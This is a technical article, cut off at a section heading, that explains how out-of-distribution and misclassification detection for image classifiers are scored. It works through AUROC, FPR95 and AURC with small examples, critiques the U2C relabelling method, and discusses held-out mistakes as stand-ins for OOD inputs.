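# Evaluating out-of-distribution detection with held-out in-distribution data, and its link to misclassification detection

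## Two detection tasks and how they are scored

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as a photograph to one of ten kinds of object. It learns from labelled examples and tends to do well on new inputs from the same distribution, which are called in-distribution (ID). Inputs from a different distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), and in most research they belong to classes absent from the training data. For example, a classifier whose only classes are "cat" and "dog" will give a photograph of an aeroplane one of those labels, though neither is correct.

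The same classifier will also misclassify some cats and dogs, so its users have two reasons to distrust an output. OOD detection means flagging inputs from outside the training distribution. Misclassification detection, or failure prediction, means flagging ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Both tasks usually use an uncertainty score, a number for each input that is higher when the classifier's output deserves less trust. A detector flags the input if its score passes a threshold and accepts it otherwise.

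Testing a score for OOD detection requires OOD examples, and developers often have none that they trust. They do have held-out data, which consists of labelled ID examples kept out of training. Whether this data can replace the missing OOD examples depends largely on how closely OOD detection agrees with misclassification detection. The two tasks agree less than their use of the same kind of score suggests.

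### Four common scores

A neural network classifier first reduces an input to a feature vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. Its last layer turns the features into one number per class, the logit z_k, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest p_k. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax output is about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

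The simplest score is 1 − max p_k, where max p_k is the maximum softmax probability. It is 0.33 in the example, and a higher score means more doubt. The maximum logit score skips the softmax step and takes −max z_k. The two scores can rank inputs differently, because adding 5 to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged but raises the maximum logit from 2 to 7. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, proposed the maximum logit for classifiers with hundreds of classes, where an ordinary ID image may resemble several classes and so get a low top probability.

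Other scores measure distance in feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector μ_c of each training class and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together. Their Mahalanobis score is the distance from an input's features f(x) to the nearest class mean,

min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

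which counts a step as large if the training features rarely vary in that direction. The method treats each class as a Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features failed a statistical test for that shape, and dropped the assumption. Their nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the input's features, scaled to unit length, to the k-th closest training example. They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes.

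### Positives and negatives

A detection test needs positives, which the detector ought to flag, and negatives, which it ought to accept.

| Task | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassification detection | ID inputs the classifier gets wrong | ID inputs the classifier gets right |
| OOD detection | OOD inputs | All ID inputs, right or wrong |

A misclassified in-distribution (ID) input counts as a positive in misclassification detection but as a negative in OOD detection. Any attempt to substitute one test for the other has to account for this difference.

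The difference between the two tasks is substantive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) separates uncertainty about which ID label fits an input from uncertainty about whether the input is ID at all. For a classifier of cats and dogs, a murky photograph that might show either animal is still ID, even though its label is uncertain. An image of an aeroplane is OOD, but the classifier may label it confidently if it happens to share the features that separate cats from dogs.

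The standard summary of a test is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positives flagged against the share of negatives flagged as the threshold moves. Its area equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting one half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That makes it easy to compute by hand. Take six inputs:

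- three ID inputs that the classifier gets right, with scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4
- one ID input that it gets wrong, with score 0.7
- two OOD inputs, with scores 0.3 and 0.6

For OOD detection, the two OOD inputs are positives and the four ID inputs are negatives, which makes eight pairs. The OOD input at 0.3 scores higher than the ID inputs at 0.1 and 0.2, and the OOD input at 0.6 scores higher than those at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The OOD input scores higher in five of the eight pairs, so the AUROC is 0.625. For misclassification detection, the mistake at 0.7 scores higher than all three correct predictions, so the AUROC is 1.

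Lowering the mistake's score from 0.7 to 0.05, with the other scores unchanged, raises the OOD AUROC to 7/8, or 0.875. It also reduces the misclassification AUROC to 0, because the mistake now scores below every correct prediction.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that scores do better on OOD tests when they leave ID mistakes unflagged, although the stated purpose of most OOD detection papers is to catch a classifier's failures. They propose dropping ID mistakes from the OOD test, which in the six-input example gives 5/6, about 0.83, whatever the mistake's score. This suits a user who wants to avoid wrong answers, but a user who wants to know whether new classes have started to arrive has more reason to keep the mistakes in, since a detector that flags every hard ID case would be a nuisance.

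### Thresholds, coverage and risk

AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. Developers commonly set it so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, which requires no OOD data. The detector then flags the remaining ID inputs, so its false-alarm rate is 5%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold, so lower is better.

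FPR95 is short for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", which fits this definition only if ID inputs count as the positives. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) follows that convention. *What Information Matters?* (2026) instead treats OOD inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that these are different metrics under one name, so FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable. AUROC does not have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the score leaves it unchanged.

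AUROC and FPR95 do not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the fraction of flagged inputs that are actually OOD does. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs with a false-alarm rate of 5% will be wrong in about five of six flags.

Misclassification detection has a second family of measures, built on the errors that slip through. Coverage is the share of inputs that the detector accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among them:

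selective risk = accepted mistakes / accepted inputs

A stricter threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is useful, also lowers selective risk. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. For a finite sample, *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) defines it as the mean of the selective risks at equally spaced coverages. If the mistake in the example scores 0.7 again, accepting the four ID inputs one at a time from the lowest score up gives selective risks of 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, so the AURC is 1/16, or about 0.06. Rejecting inputs at random would give an expected risk of 1/4 at every coverage.

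If the mistake's score is 0.05, the mistake is accepted first. The risks become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC rises to about 0.52, twice the random figure. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider this steep rise a flaw because selective risk divides by the number of accepted inputs, so a few very confident mistakes can dominate the average. Their alternative, AUGRC, divides by the number of all inputs and would give about 0.06 and 0.25 for the two cases. Using AUGRC instead of AURC substantially changed the rankings of 13 scores on five of six datasets.

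AURC also depends on the classifier's accuracy, which the misclassification AUROC does not measure. Jaeger and colleagues favour AURC for that reason. The difference matters because some detection scores come with their own training procedure, and a procedure that adds easily detected mistakes can raise the AUROC while making the classifier worse.

A detector can also reduce prediction error without separating OOD from ID inputs well. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the properties of materials, reports detectors whose average AUROC for telling OOD from ID data was near chance. In the median case, all of them still reduced prediction error more than random abstention did.

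### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, posed both tasks together and tested one score, maximum softmax probability, on both. Some of their AUROC figures, in per cent:

| ID data | Mistakes against correct predictions | OOD against ID inputs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 93 | 95 (scene photographs) |
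| CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes | 87 | 91 (scene photographs) |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 97 | 85 (typeface letters) |
| IMDB film reviews | 82 | 95 (product reviews) |
| Wall Street Journal text, tagged by part of speech | 96 | 80 (tweets), 61 (weblogs) |

These are historical numbers from small networks, but they established that one easily computed score carries information about both problems. They also show that a model with a high figure on one task may not have a high figure on the other. The film-review classifier has the lowest figure for mistakes and shares the highest for OOD inputs. The newspaper tagger is strong on mistakes but close to chance on weblogs, which are nearer in style to newswire than tweets are. Li and colleagues still described the score as highly competitive in 2025.

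The confidence score is useful for ranking predictions, but not as a probability. The digit classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%, and the CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 80% confidence on its mistakes, but correct predictions tended to score even higher.

Hendrycks and Gimpel describe the ID side of the OOD test inconsistently. Their general description mentions correctly classified ID examples, but their account of the image experiments includes all test examples. Including the misclassified examples can change the AUROC by at most the classifier's error rate, because the AUROC against all ID inputs is an average of the AUROC against correct predictions and the AUROC against mistakes, weighted by the share of inputs in each group. The limit is 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10, where the classifier got 5% of test images wrong, and 21 on CIFAR-100.

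### Why the ID side must be held out

Both tests need ID inputs that were not used in training. A network fits its training examples closely and makes few mistakes on them, so a misclassification test on training data would have hardly any positives. An OOD test could still be run on training data, but it would overstate the detector's performance. Training examples tend to get lower uncertainty scores than fresh ID inputs, so the test would partly measure the difference between seen and unseen inputs. With the nearest-neighbour score, for example, a training example is in the stored set and lies at distance zero from itself. A threshold that gives 5% false alarms on training data can be expected to give more in use.

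Tuning a detector's settings requires a further split of the data. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, that earlier work chose these settings on the test data and so risked overoptimistic results. They divide the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images into 1,000 for tuning and 9,000 for the final test.

### Why OOD examples are hard to supply

ID inputs are easy to set aside, but OOD inputs have to come from somewhere else. The set of unknown classes is unbounded, as Valdenegro-Toro (2026) observes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Researchers usually use an external OOD set, a separate dataset whose classes do not overlap with the ID classes.

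Zhang and colleagues divide these sets into near-OOD sets, which closely resemble the ID classes, and far-OOD sets, which clearly differ from them. For CIFAR-10, the near-OOD sets contain photographs of other objects, and the far-OOD sets contain digits, textures and scenes. They found no clear semantic boundary for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so they grouped its OOD sets by how hard they were to detect. Detectors can do little better than chance on near-OOD inputs. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, the Mahalanobis score reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

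Covariate shift changes the inputs but not how labels depend on them. For example, the correct label for a blurred photo of a dog is still "dog". Zhang and colleagues count such images as ID, so flagging one as OOD is a false alarm, even though blur makes the classifier more likely to mislabel it.

An external test set may not resemble the data a detector receives in use, and the choice of set can change which detector scores better. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 detectors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. ODIN, which builds on softmax probabilities, missed 4% of images from Tiny ImageNet, a set of everyday objects, and 51% of images of house numbers. SNGP, which uses a Gaussian process, missed 14% of the Tiny ImageNet images and 5% of the house numbers. A developer who tested only on Tiny ImageNet would have picked ODIN, despite its much higher miss rate on house numbers.

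Later benchmarks also suggest that the best detector depends on the setting. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), a comparison of detectors that need no training on the ID data, the winner changed in 7 of 13 deployment settings. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) warns that the top methods on natural photographs are likely to be a poor choice for medical images. External sets can also contain images that are not OOD. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR, and *ICONIC-444* (2026) notes that a network pre-trained on a large image collection may already have been trained on the supposedly unseen material.

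A developer without a trustworthy external OOD dataset can still get positive examples from held-out data. The OOD label can go to inputs above some uncertainty threshold, inputs the classifier gets wrong, or examples from classes left out of training entirely.

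## Relabelling the most uncertain held-out inputs as out-of-distribution

If the usual 95% threshold θ is set on the uncertainty scores u(x) of 1,000 held-out inputs, 50 of them score θ or more. The system then rejects any input with u(x) ≥ θ and classifies the rest. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) calls this rule reject-or-classify.

We don't know how many OOD inputs the rule will catch, because that depends on their values of u, and none of the 1,000 inputs is OOD.

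Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also object that reject-or-classify keeps two kinds of uncertainty apart. They treat u(x) as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the model's lack of knowledge about an input, and the softmax output as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the real ambiguity between classes. The rule rejects an input whose u(x) is slightly too high, even if the input matches one class very strongly. Its implied probability that an input is OOD is also always either 0 or 1. Finally, u(x) and the logits may be on unrelated scales. A Mahalanobis distance, for example, might run into the thousands while the logits stay below 20.

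Their alternative, unified uncertainty calibration (U2C), adds an OOD class to the classifier's c classes and derives that class's logit from the uncertainty score.

### Fitting the extra class

With the same 1,000 held-out inputs, the method works as follows:

1. Compute θ as before.
2. Change the labels of the 50 inputs with u(x) ≥ θ to c+1. The other 950 keep their true labels.
3. Fit a non-linear function τ_u that turns the score into an extra logit. The best function is the one with the lowest cross-entropy on the 1,000 inputs, which is the average of −log(probability given to the label).
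4. For each new input, apply the softmax to the c ordinary logits and the extra logit τ_u(u(x)) together.

The network does not change. Its logits first go through temperature scaling, which divides them all by one constant chosen on held-out data.

For example, an input with logits of 2, 1 and 0 whose score maps to an extra logit of 3 gets probabilities of 0.24, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.64, so the system rejects it. A second input with the same score but logits of 6, 1 and 0 gets 0.94 for the first class and 0.05 for the extra class, so the system accepts it, whereas reject-or-classify would have treated the two inputs alike.

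It helps to look at what the fit in step 3 learns. Let q(x) be the probability of the extra class, and let p_y(x) be the probability that the original softmax gave to the true class y. Adding the extra class leaves the proportions among the others unchanged, so the true class now gets p_y(x)(1 − q(x)). The loss on one held-out input is therefore

−log q(x) if its label is now c+1,

−log p_y(x) − log(1 − q(x)) otherwise.

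The function τ_u affects only q, so the term with the true class is constant during the fit. Step 3 is a binary regression on whether an input is among the 50, and it would give the same τ_u if the held-out inputs had no class labels.

That question also has a trivial answer, because an input is among the 50 exactly when u(x) ≥ θ. If τ_u were flexible enough to jump from a very low value to a very high one at θ, it would bring the q terms close to zero, and U2C would reduce to the older reject-or-classify rule. U2C differs from that rule only to the extent that something prevents this jump, such as a limit on the shape of τ_u or stopping the fitting early.

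### Where the two rules disagree

U2C rejects an input when the extra logit is at least as large as the largest ordinary logit. This rule and the threshold on u together divide all inputs into four regions.

| Region | u(x) | Largest ordinary logit | Reject-or-classify | U2C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | below θ | above the extra logit | classifies | classifies |
| B | below θ | at or below the extra logit | classifies | rejects |
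| C | θ or more | above the extra logit | rejects | classifies |
| D | θ or more | at or below the extra logit | rejects | rejects |

Region B holds inputs with an ordinary score but no strong match to any class. Region C holds inputs with a high score that the classifier still matches strongly to a class. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call C the "Dunning-Kruger" region because the network is confident there despite having had little training data in that region.

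Their Lemma 5.1 compares the error rates of the two rules. For an OOD input, rejection is the only right answer. Reject-or-classify therefore errs in A and B, and U2C errs in A and C. Subtracting gives

err_out(reject-or-classify) − err_out(U2C) = P_out(B) − P_out(C),

where P_out(B) is the share of OOD inputs that fall in B. The published proof swaps B and C in the intermediate step, but the lemma itself is right.

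For an ID input, rejection always counts as an error, and classification counts as one only if the class is wrong. Let e_B and e_C be the classifier's error rates on ID inputs in those regions. Both rules do the same thing in A and D, so those terms cancel. In B, reject-or-classify errs at the rate e_B and U2C errs every time, while in C it is the other way round. The difference is

err_in(reject-or-classify) − err_in(U2C) = P_in(C)(1 − e_C) − P_in(B)(1 − e_B).

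U2C gains the correct answers in C and loses the correct answers in B. ID inputs in C therefore favour U2C, if the classifier gets some of them right. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz write that reject-or-classify wins when many ID inputs lie in C and few in B, but their lemma implies the opposite.

For illustration, suppose that 20 of the 1,000 ID inputs lie in C, where the classifier gets 15 right, and 30 lie in B, where it gets 9 right. U2C then makes six fewer errors per thousand. But if another 30 lie in D, U2C also rejects 60 ID inputs instead of 50, which raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 6%. Any gain on OOD inputs could then come partly from rejecting more inputs overall.

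On the held-out data, B and C are the regions where τ_u failed to fit its training labels. U2C rejects the inputs in B even though they kept their true labels, and it classifies the inputs in C even though they are labelled c+1. All of the method's advantage in accept-or-reject decisions comes from such misfits. This is possible because the labels were only a rough guide, and it means that a closer fit is not necessarily better.

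Lemma 5.2 concerns negative log-likelihood, which is −log of the probability given to the correct label and is infinite when that probability is zero. Reject-or-classify rejects about 5% of ID inputs by design and gives their true classes probability zero, so its average negative log-likelihood on ID data is infinite. Its average on OOD data is also infinite if it accepts even one OOD input. U2C avoids this by giving every class some probability.

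Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz expect most of the method's benefit to come from these softer outputs. The lemma is weak evidence for that, because almost any softening would work as well. Suppose reject-or-classify gave the extra class a probability of 0.99 when rejecting and 0.01 when accepting, and divided the remaining probability among the other classes in the classifier's proportions. This would add about 0.24 per input to the loss on ID data, without relabelling or fitting anything.

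### Results on ImageNet

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz split the ImageNet validation set in half. They used the first half to set θ and fit the calibration functions, and the second half for testing. They tried four scores: maximum logit, a version of the Mahalanobis distance, nearest-neighbour distance, and ASH, which removes many of the network's internal activations before computing a score.

The table gives the error of reject-or-classify in per cent for one network, ResNet50, with the change from switching to U2C in brackets. On ID and shifted images, wrong classes and rejections both count as errors. On OOD images, the error is the share the system accepts.

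| Images | Maximum logit | ASH | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID, calibration half | 25.1 (+0.2) | 25.6 (0.0) | 24.9 (0.0) | 26.7 (−0.2) |
| ID, test half | 25.2 (+0.2) | 25.8 (0.0) | 34.1 (−0.5) | 27.4 (−0.3) |
| Shifted: newly collected photos (ImageNet-v2) | 38.7 (+0.4) | 39.0 (+0.2) | 49.8 (−0.5) | 40.3 (0.0) |
| Shifted: corrupted photos (ImageNet-C) | 67.7 (+0.5) | 69.7 (+0.2) | 77.1 (+0.2) | 72.7 (+1.0) |
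| Shifted: artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) | 79.8 (+0.4) | 78.7 (+0.3) | 87.4 (0.0) | 81.4 (+0.7) |
| Near-OOD: NINCO | 77.2 (−2.2) | 67.6 (−1.4) | 30.8 (−0.4) | 73.3 (−5.1) |
| Near-OOD: SSB-Hard | 84.8 (−1.7) | 83.2 (−1.1) | 47.2 (0.0) | 87.1 (−2.0) |
| Far-OOD: iNaturalist | 51.8 (−3.5) | 15.9 (−0.2) | 16.5 (−2.2) | 58.5 (−7.4) |
| Far-OOD: Texture | 52.9 (−2.9) | 16.3 (+0.3) | 28.0 (−3.1) | 10.5 (−1.2) |
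| Far-OOD: OpenImage-O | 58.6 (−3.3) | 34.6 (−1.3) | 21.5 (−1.9) | 55.3 (−5.9) |

U2C lowered the error in 18 of the 20 comparisons on OOD sets, by up to 7.4 points. Under covariate shift, it raised the error in 9 of 12 comparisons, by at most one point. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz used a single fixed split, so the results have no error bars.

Some of the gains may reflect only a different threshold. With the maximum logit score, U2C compares the largest logit with a function of that same logit. If τ_u is increasing, this is equivalent to applying a single cut-off, so U2C makes the same decisions as reject-or-classify with a different threshold. The error rises a little on every ID and shifted set and falls on every OOD set, as it would if the threshold had moved down. A developer could get the same result by rejecting, say, 6% of held-out inputs instead of 5%.

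The nearest-neighbour results are more impressive, because U2C lowered the error on all five OOD sets and also on the ID test half. Rejecting more ID inputs never reduces the ID error, so a lower threshold could not have produced this result. In this case, combining the score with the logits improved the decisions.

Even so, the choice of score affects the error much more than the choice of rule. Under reject-or-classify, the error on NINCO ranges from 30.8% to 77.2% depending on the score, and switching to U2C changes each of these errors by at most 5.1 points.

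The Mahalanobis column looks best on NINCO and SSB-Hard, but its threshold rejects too many images in the test half of the ID data. Its error rises from 24.9% on the calibration half to 34.1% on the test half. The classifier seems about equally accurate on both halves, since the maximum logit errors are 25.1% and 25.2%, so the extra errors must be rejections of images it would have classified correctly. The false-alarm rate on the test half is therefore at least 9%, not 5%, and the same excess of rejections will also explain some of the column's success on OOD images.

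The paper does not explain the gap. The gap may arise because the class means and the covariance matrix came from the calibration half, which has only about 25 images per class. Images used to compute a mean lie closer to it than new images do. The gap was 7.7 points for ResNet152, a larger network of the same family, and 2.3 points for a vision transformer, whose shorter feature vectors allow less of this kind of overfitting.

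Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also report expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy among inputs with similar confidence. U2C lowered it in all 20 comparisons on OOD sets, by 0.7 to 5.3 points. Part of this reduction would occur even if the score were uninformative, because any confidence is too high when the system wrongly accepts an OOD input, and an extra class always takes some probability away from the others. For example, an extra logit of 1 would reduce a top probability of 0.67 to 0.53.

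On the ID test half, calibration error improved by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Reject-or-classify assigns full confidence to a wrong answer whenever it rejects an ID input. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, these rejections can contribute up to 5 points of calibration error. U2C removed little of that error, which suggests that the fitted τ_u was not far from a step function that jumps at θ.

### Labels that come from the score

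The 50 relabelled inputs cannot also serve as a small OOD test set, because the score being tested was used to select them. Suppose each of the 1,000 inputs is given a random number as its score and the top 50 are relabelled. Each of the 50 scores higher than each of the other 950, so the random score ranks all 47,500 pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 1, although its AUROC would be 0.5 with real OOD inputs.

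Reversing a good score would also give an AUROC of 1, because the 50 inputs at the other end would be relabelled as out-of-distribution instead. The test therefore can't identify even a score that ranks inputs in reverse order.

Judging one score by labels from another does not help either. If the maximum logit supplies the labels, it gets an AUROC of 1 and the nearest-neighbour distance usually gets less, and the reverse is true if the distance supplies them. This test measures how much the two scores agree about which ID inputs are most unusual, and they might agree because both respond to blur or poor lighting.

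The labels let the system convert a distance in arbitrary units into a logit it can compare with the others, which addresses one of the original complaints about reject-or-classify. But the scale of that logit depends on the choice of 5%. With a threshold at the 99th percentile, step 2 would relabel 10 inputs instead of 50, and the same input would tend to get a lower probability of being OOD. The held-out data gives no reason to prefer either percentage, because it contains no OOD inputs.

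### What calibration over c+1 classes guarantees

Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz describe their method as a reduction from a hard problem, combining two kinds of uncertainty over c classes, to a familiar one with existing tools, calibrating a classifier over c+1 classes. The reduction is valid, but any guarantee from those tools applies to the distribution that supplied the calibration data, which here is ID inputs with the top 5% relabelled. If the output is well calibrated on this distribution, then about 60% of inputs with a probability of 0.6 for the extra class lie in the top 5% of ID scores, which does not mean that 60% are OOD.

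Even the narrower statement needs checking. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma found that scaling methods such as temperature scaling are less well calibrated than reported, and that the techniques then in use could not estimate by how much. Histogram binning, which replaces the outputs in each bin with one value, has a measurable calibration error but needs more data. In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) derived upper limits on the calibration error of a two-class classifier that hold for finite samples and any data distribution. One result requires that the relation between confidence and accuracy does not fluctuate too much, and another removes this requirement by modifying the classifier. A developer could apply these limits to predictions of whether an input belongs to the relabelled 5%, but they would still hold only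 for ID data.

If real OOD inputs were distributed exactly like the relabelled ones, U2C would reject the same share of them as in the held-out data, but its probabilities would still be misleading. If 50 such OOD inputs arrived with 1,000 new ID inputs, about 50 of the ID inputs would also score above θ and be indistinguishable from the OOD ones. Only about half of the inputs above θ would then be OOD, although every input above θ in the calibration data was labelled c+1.

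Real OOD inputs are not distributed like the relabelled ones. Every relabelled input scores at least θ, so reject-or-classify would reject all OOD images if they resembled these inputs. In the experiments, it failed to reject between 10.5% and 87.1% of OOD images, depending on the score and the OOD set.

Good results on ID data can hide poor OOD detection. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz also tried a variant of the method with a linear τ_u. With the ASH score, it reduced the calibration error on the ID test half by 5.1 points compared with reject-or-classify, while the non-linear version reduced it by 0.6. It also slightly reduced the classification error. A developer who had only ID data and looked at these two measures would have chosen the linear version, but it raised the share of missed OOD images from 15.9% to 50.3% on iNaturalist and from 16.3% to 51.8% on Texture.

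### Related methods and other sources of labels

No one appears to have published an attempt to repeat or extend the U2C experiments. The idea of an extra class is older than U2C and still in use. Deep Gamblers, a 2019 method described in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), trains the network from the start with an additional class for abstaining. *Socrates Loss* (2026) adds an "unknown" class during training and penalizes the network when a wrong class gets a higher probability than the unknown class. This penalty depends on the true label, so whether the classifier is correct affects what it learns about the extra class, whereas in U2C correctness has no effect on τ_u.

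Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, tackle the same problem of balancing two kinds of uncertainty without relabelling anything. They start from an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same task, and treat disagreement among the networks as epistemic uncertainty. If f_m(x) is the logit vector of network m and f̄(x) is the average over the ensemble, they replace f_m(x) with

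[f̄(x) + c₂(f_m(x) − f̄(x))] / c₁

and then average the resulting softmax outputs. The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature, and c₂ stretches or shrinks the disagreement. They choose both to give the lowest negative log-likelihood on the true held-out labels. In tests on text classification, this lowered the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with leading calibration methods.

Fitting to the true labels of held-out data can show that disagreement between the networks is a useless measure of uncertainty on ID inputs, which score-derived labels cannot show. If the networks disagreed at random, stretching the disagreement would not help predict the true labels, so a large c₂ would not improve the fit. The ID labels do not show whether disagreement also rises on OOD inputs.

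Another option is to add real OOD images to the ID calibration data. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) tests this with a small set of images unrelated to the task, such as textures. The procedure gives each of these images a uniform label, with equal probability for every class, and then fits the temperature as usual. It does not use a score to decide which images are OOD, so it avoids the circularity, but the developer has to find suitable images, and these may not resemble the OOD images that turn up in use.

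Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz themselves suggest a change that needs no outside images. For applications where a wrong answer is more dangerous than no answer, they ask whether it might help to give the label c+1 to the classifier's confident mistakes on held-out data. These labels would depend on the true classes, so a useless score could do badly when tested against them.

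## Using the classifier's mistakes as stand-ins for out-of-distribution inputs

Labels that depend on the true classes are easy to get from held-out data. Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 held-out inputs right. A developer can treat the other 200 as if they were OOD:

1. Run the classifier on every held-out input and compare each prediction with the true label.
2. Label the wrong predictions as positives and the right ones as negatives.
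3. Compute the AUROC of each candidate score and keep the best score, or choose the threshold that best separates the two groups.

This method uses the ordinary misclassification test to evaluate out-of-distribution detection. Unlike labels set by an uncertainty threshold, the labels "correct" and "misclassified" do not depend on the score being evaluated, so a random score gets an AUROC of about 0.5, and reversing a score with an AUROC of 0.9 gives 0.1.

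The hope that mistakes resemble OOD inputs goes back to Hendrycks and Gimpel, who found that both tend to get a lower maximum softmax probability than correct predictions. But both can get lower probabilities than correct predictions and still differ a good deal from each other.

### An early test with thresholds

DeVries and Taylor (2018), in *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, used mistakes to set an OOD threshold. Their network has an extra output c, a confidence between 0 and 1, which it learns by asking for hints. During training, the method mixes the softmax output p with the correct answer y, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

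p′ = c·p + (1 − c)·y

The loss is −log p′ for the true class, plus a penalty of −λ log c. Lowering the confidence c gives the network a bigger hint but increases the penalty, so it reduces the total loss only on inputs that the network would otherwise get wrong. The uncertainty score is 1 − c.

The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, and the OOD set combined images from Tiny ImageNet and two scene collections. One threshold was tuned on OOD images and the other only on the classifiers' mistakes on CIFAR-10. Both thresholds minimize detection error, which is the average of the false positive and false negative rates. The table gives the detection error on the OOD task, in per cent.

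| Network | Softmax, tuned on OOD images | Softmax, tuned on mistakes | Learned confidence, tuned on OOD images | Learned confidence, tuned on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 11.6 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 12.7 |
| WideResNet | 12.4 | 12.5 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| VGG13 | 11.7 | 12.3 | 9.1 | 10.8 |

Without OOD images, results were 0.1 to 0.6 points worse with the softmax score and 0.9 to 1.8 points worse with the learned confidence. On DenseNet, this reversed the ranking of the two scores.

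In every test, the threshold tuned on mistakes flagged more inputs than the best OOD threshold, so it missed fewer OOD images but raised more false alarms. DeVries and Taylor therefore called mistakes a conservative proxy for OOD examples. The experiment is now mostly of historical interest because it covers small images, three older networks and a single pooled OOD set.

### Learning a score from mistakes

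Held-out mistakes can also shape the score itself. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, start from the Gini score, 1 − Σ p_k², which equals the sum of p_i p_j over all pairs of different classes. It treats every pair alike, so an output of half cat and half dog scores the same as one of half cat and half ship. Their relative uncertainty (REL-U) gives each pair a weight:

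s(x) = Σ_{i≠j} d_ij p_i p_j

To find the weights, they run the classifier on a tuning split of held-out data. Let M_ij be the average of p_i p_j over the mistakes in that split, and C_ij the average over the correct predictions. Up to a common scale,

d_ij = max(0, λM_ij − (1 − λ)C_ij),

where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. A pair gets a large weight if the classifier tends to divide its probability between those two classes when it is wrong. On CIFAR-10, where the network labelled most of its misclassified dogs as cats, the cat–dog pair got a high weight.

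Dadalto and colleagues measured the share of mistakes accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of correct predictions. For a ResNet-34 trained in the standard way on CIFAR-10, REL-U accepted 14.1% of mistakes, compared with 14.3% for Doctor, an earlier method based on the Gini score, and 25.8% for maximum softmax probability. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 32.7%, 34.9% and 42.9%. The methods had similar AUROCs. REL-U did worse than Doctor on a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, accepting 37.6% of mistakes compared with Doctor's 24.5%.

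A larger tuning split generally helped, especially on CIFAR-100. The difference is probably due to the number of weights, since CIFAR-10 has 45 pairs of classes and CIFAR-100 has 4,950. At the accuracies reported for ResNet-34, 1,000 tuning inputs would contain about 46 mistakes on CIFAR-10 and 210 on CIFAR-100, so the CIFAR-100 network has far fewer mistakes per weight.

Two further experiments used test data that did not match the training data. The first used CIFAR-10C, which applies 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, to CIFAR-10 test images. REL-U learned only from mistakes on clean images, but it still did better than Doctor overall at detecting mistakes on the most heavily corrupted images. The second used CIFAR-100 images as OOD inputs, but its tuning split contained equal numbers of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images. It therefore tested learning from real OOD examples and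 does not show whether mistakes could have replaced them.

The classifier's mistakes may not be good stand-ins for out-of-distribution inputs. Given an unfamiliar image, the classifier may split its probability between ship and frog, which it rarely confuses on ID images. REL-U would give that pair a small weight, so it might rate the image as less uncertain than the plain Gini score would.

### When the stand-in is exact

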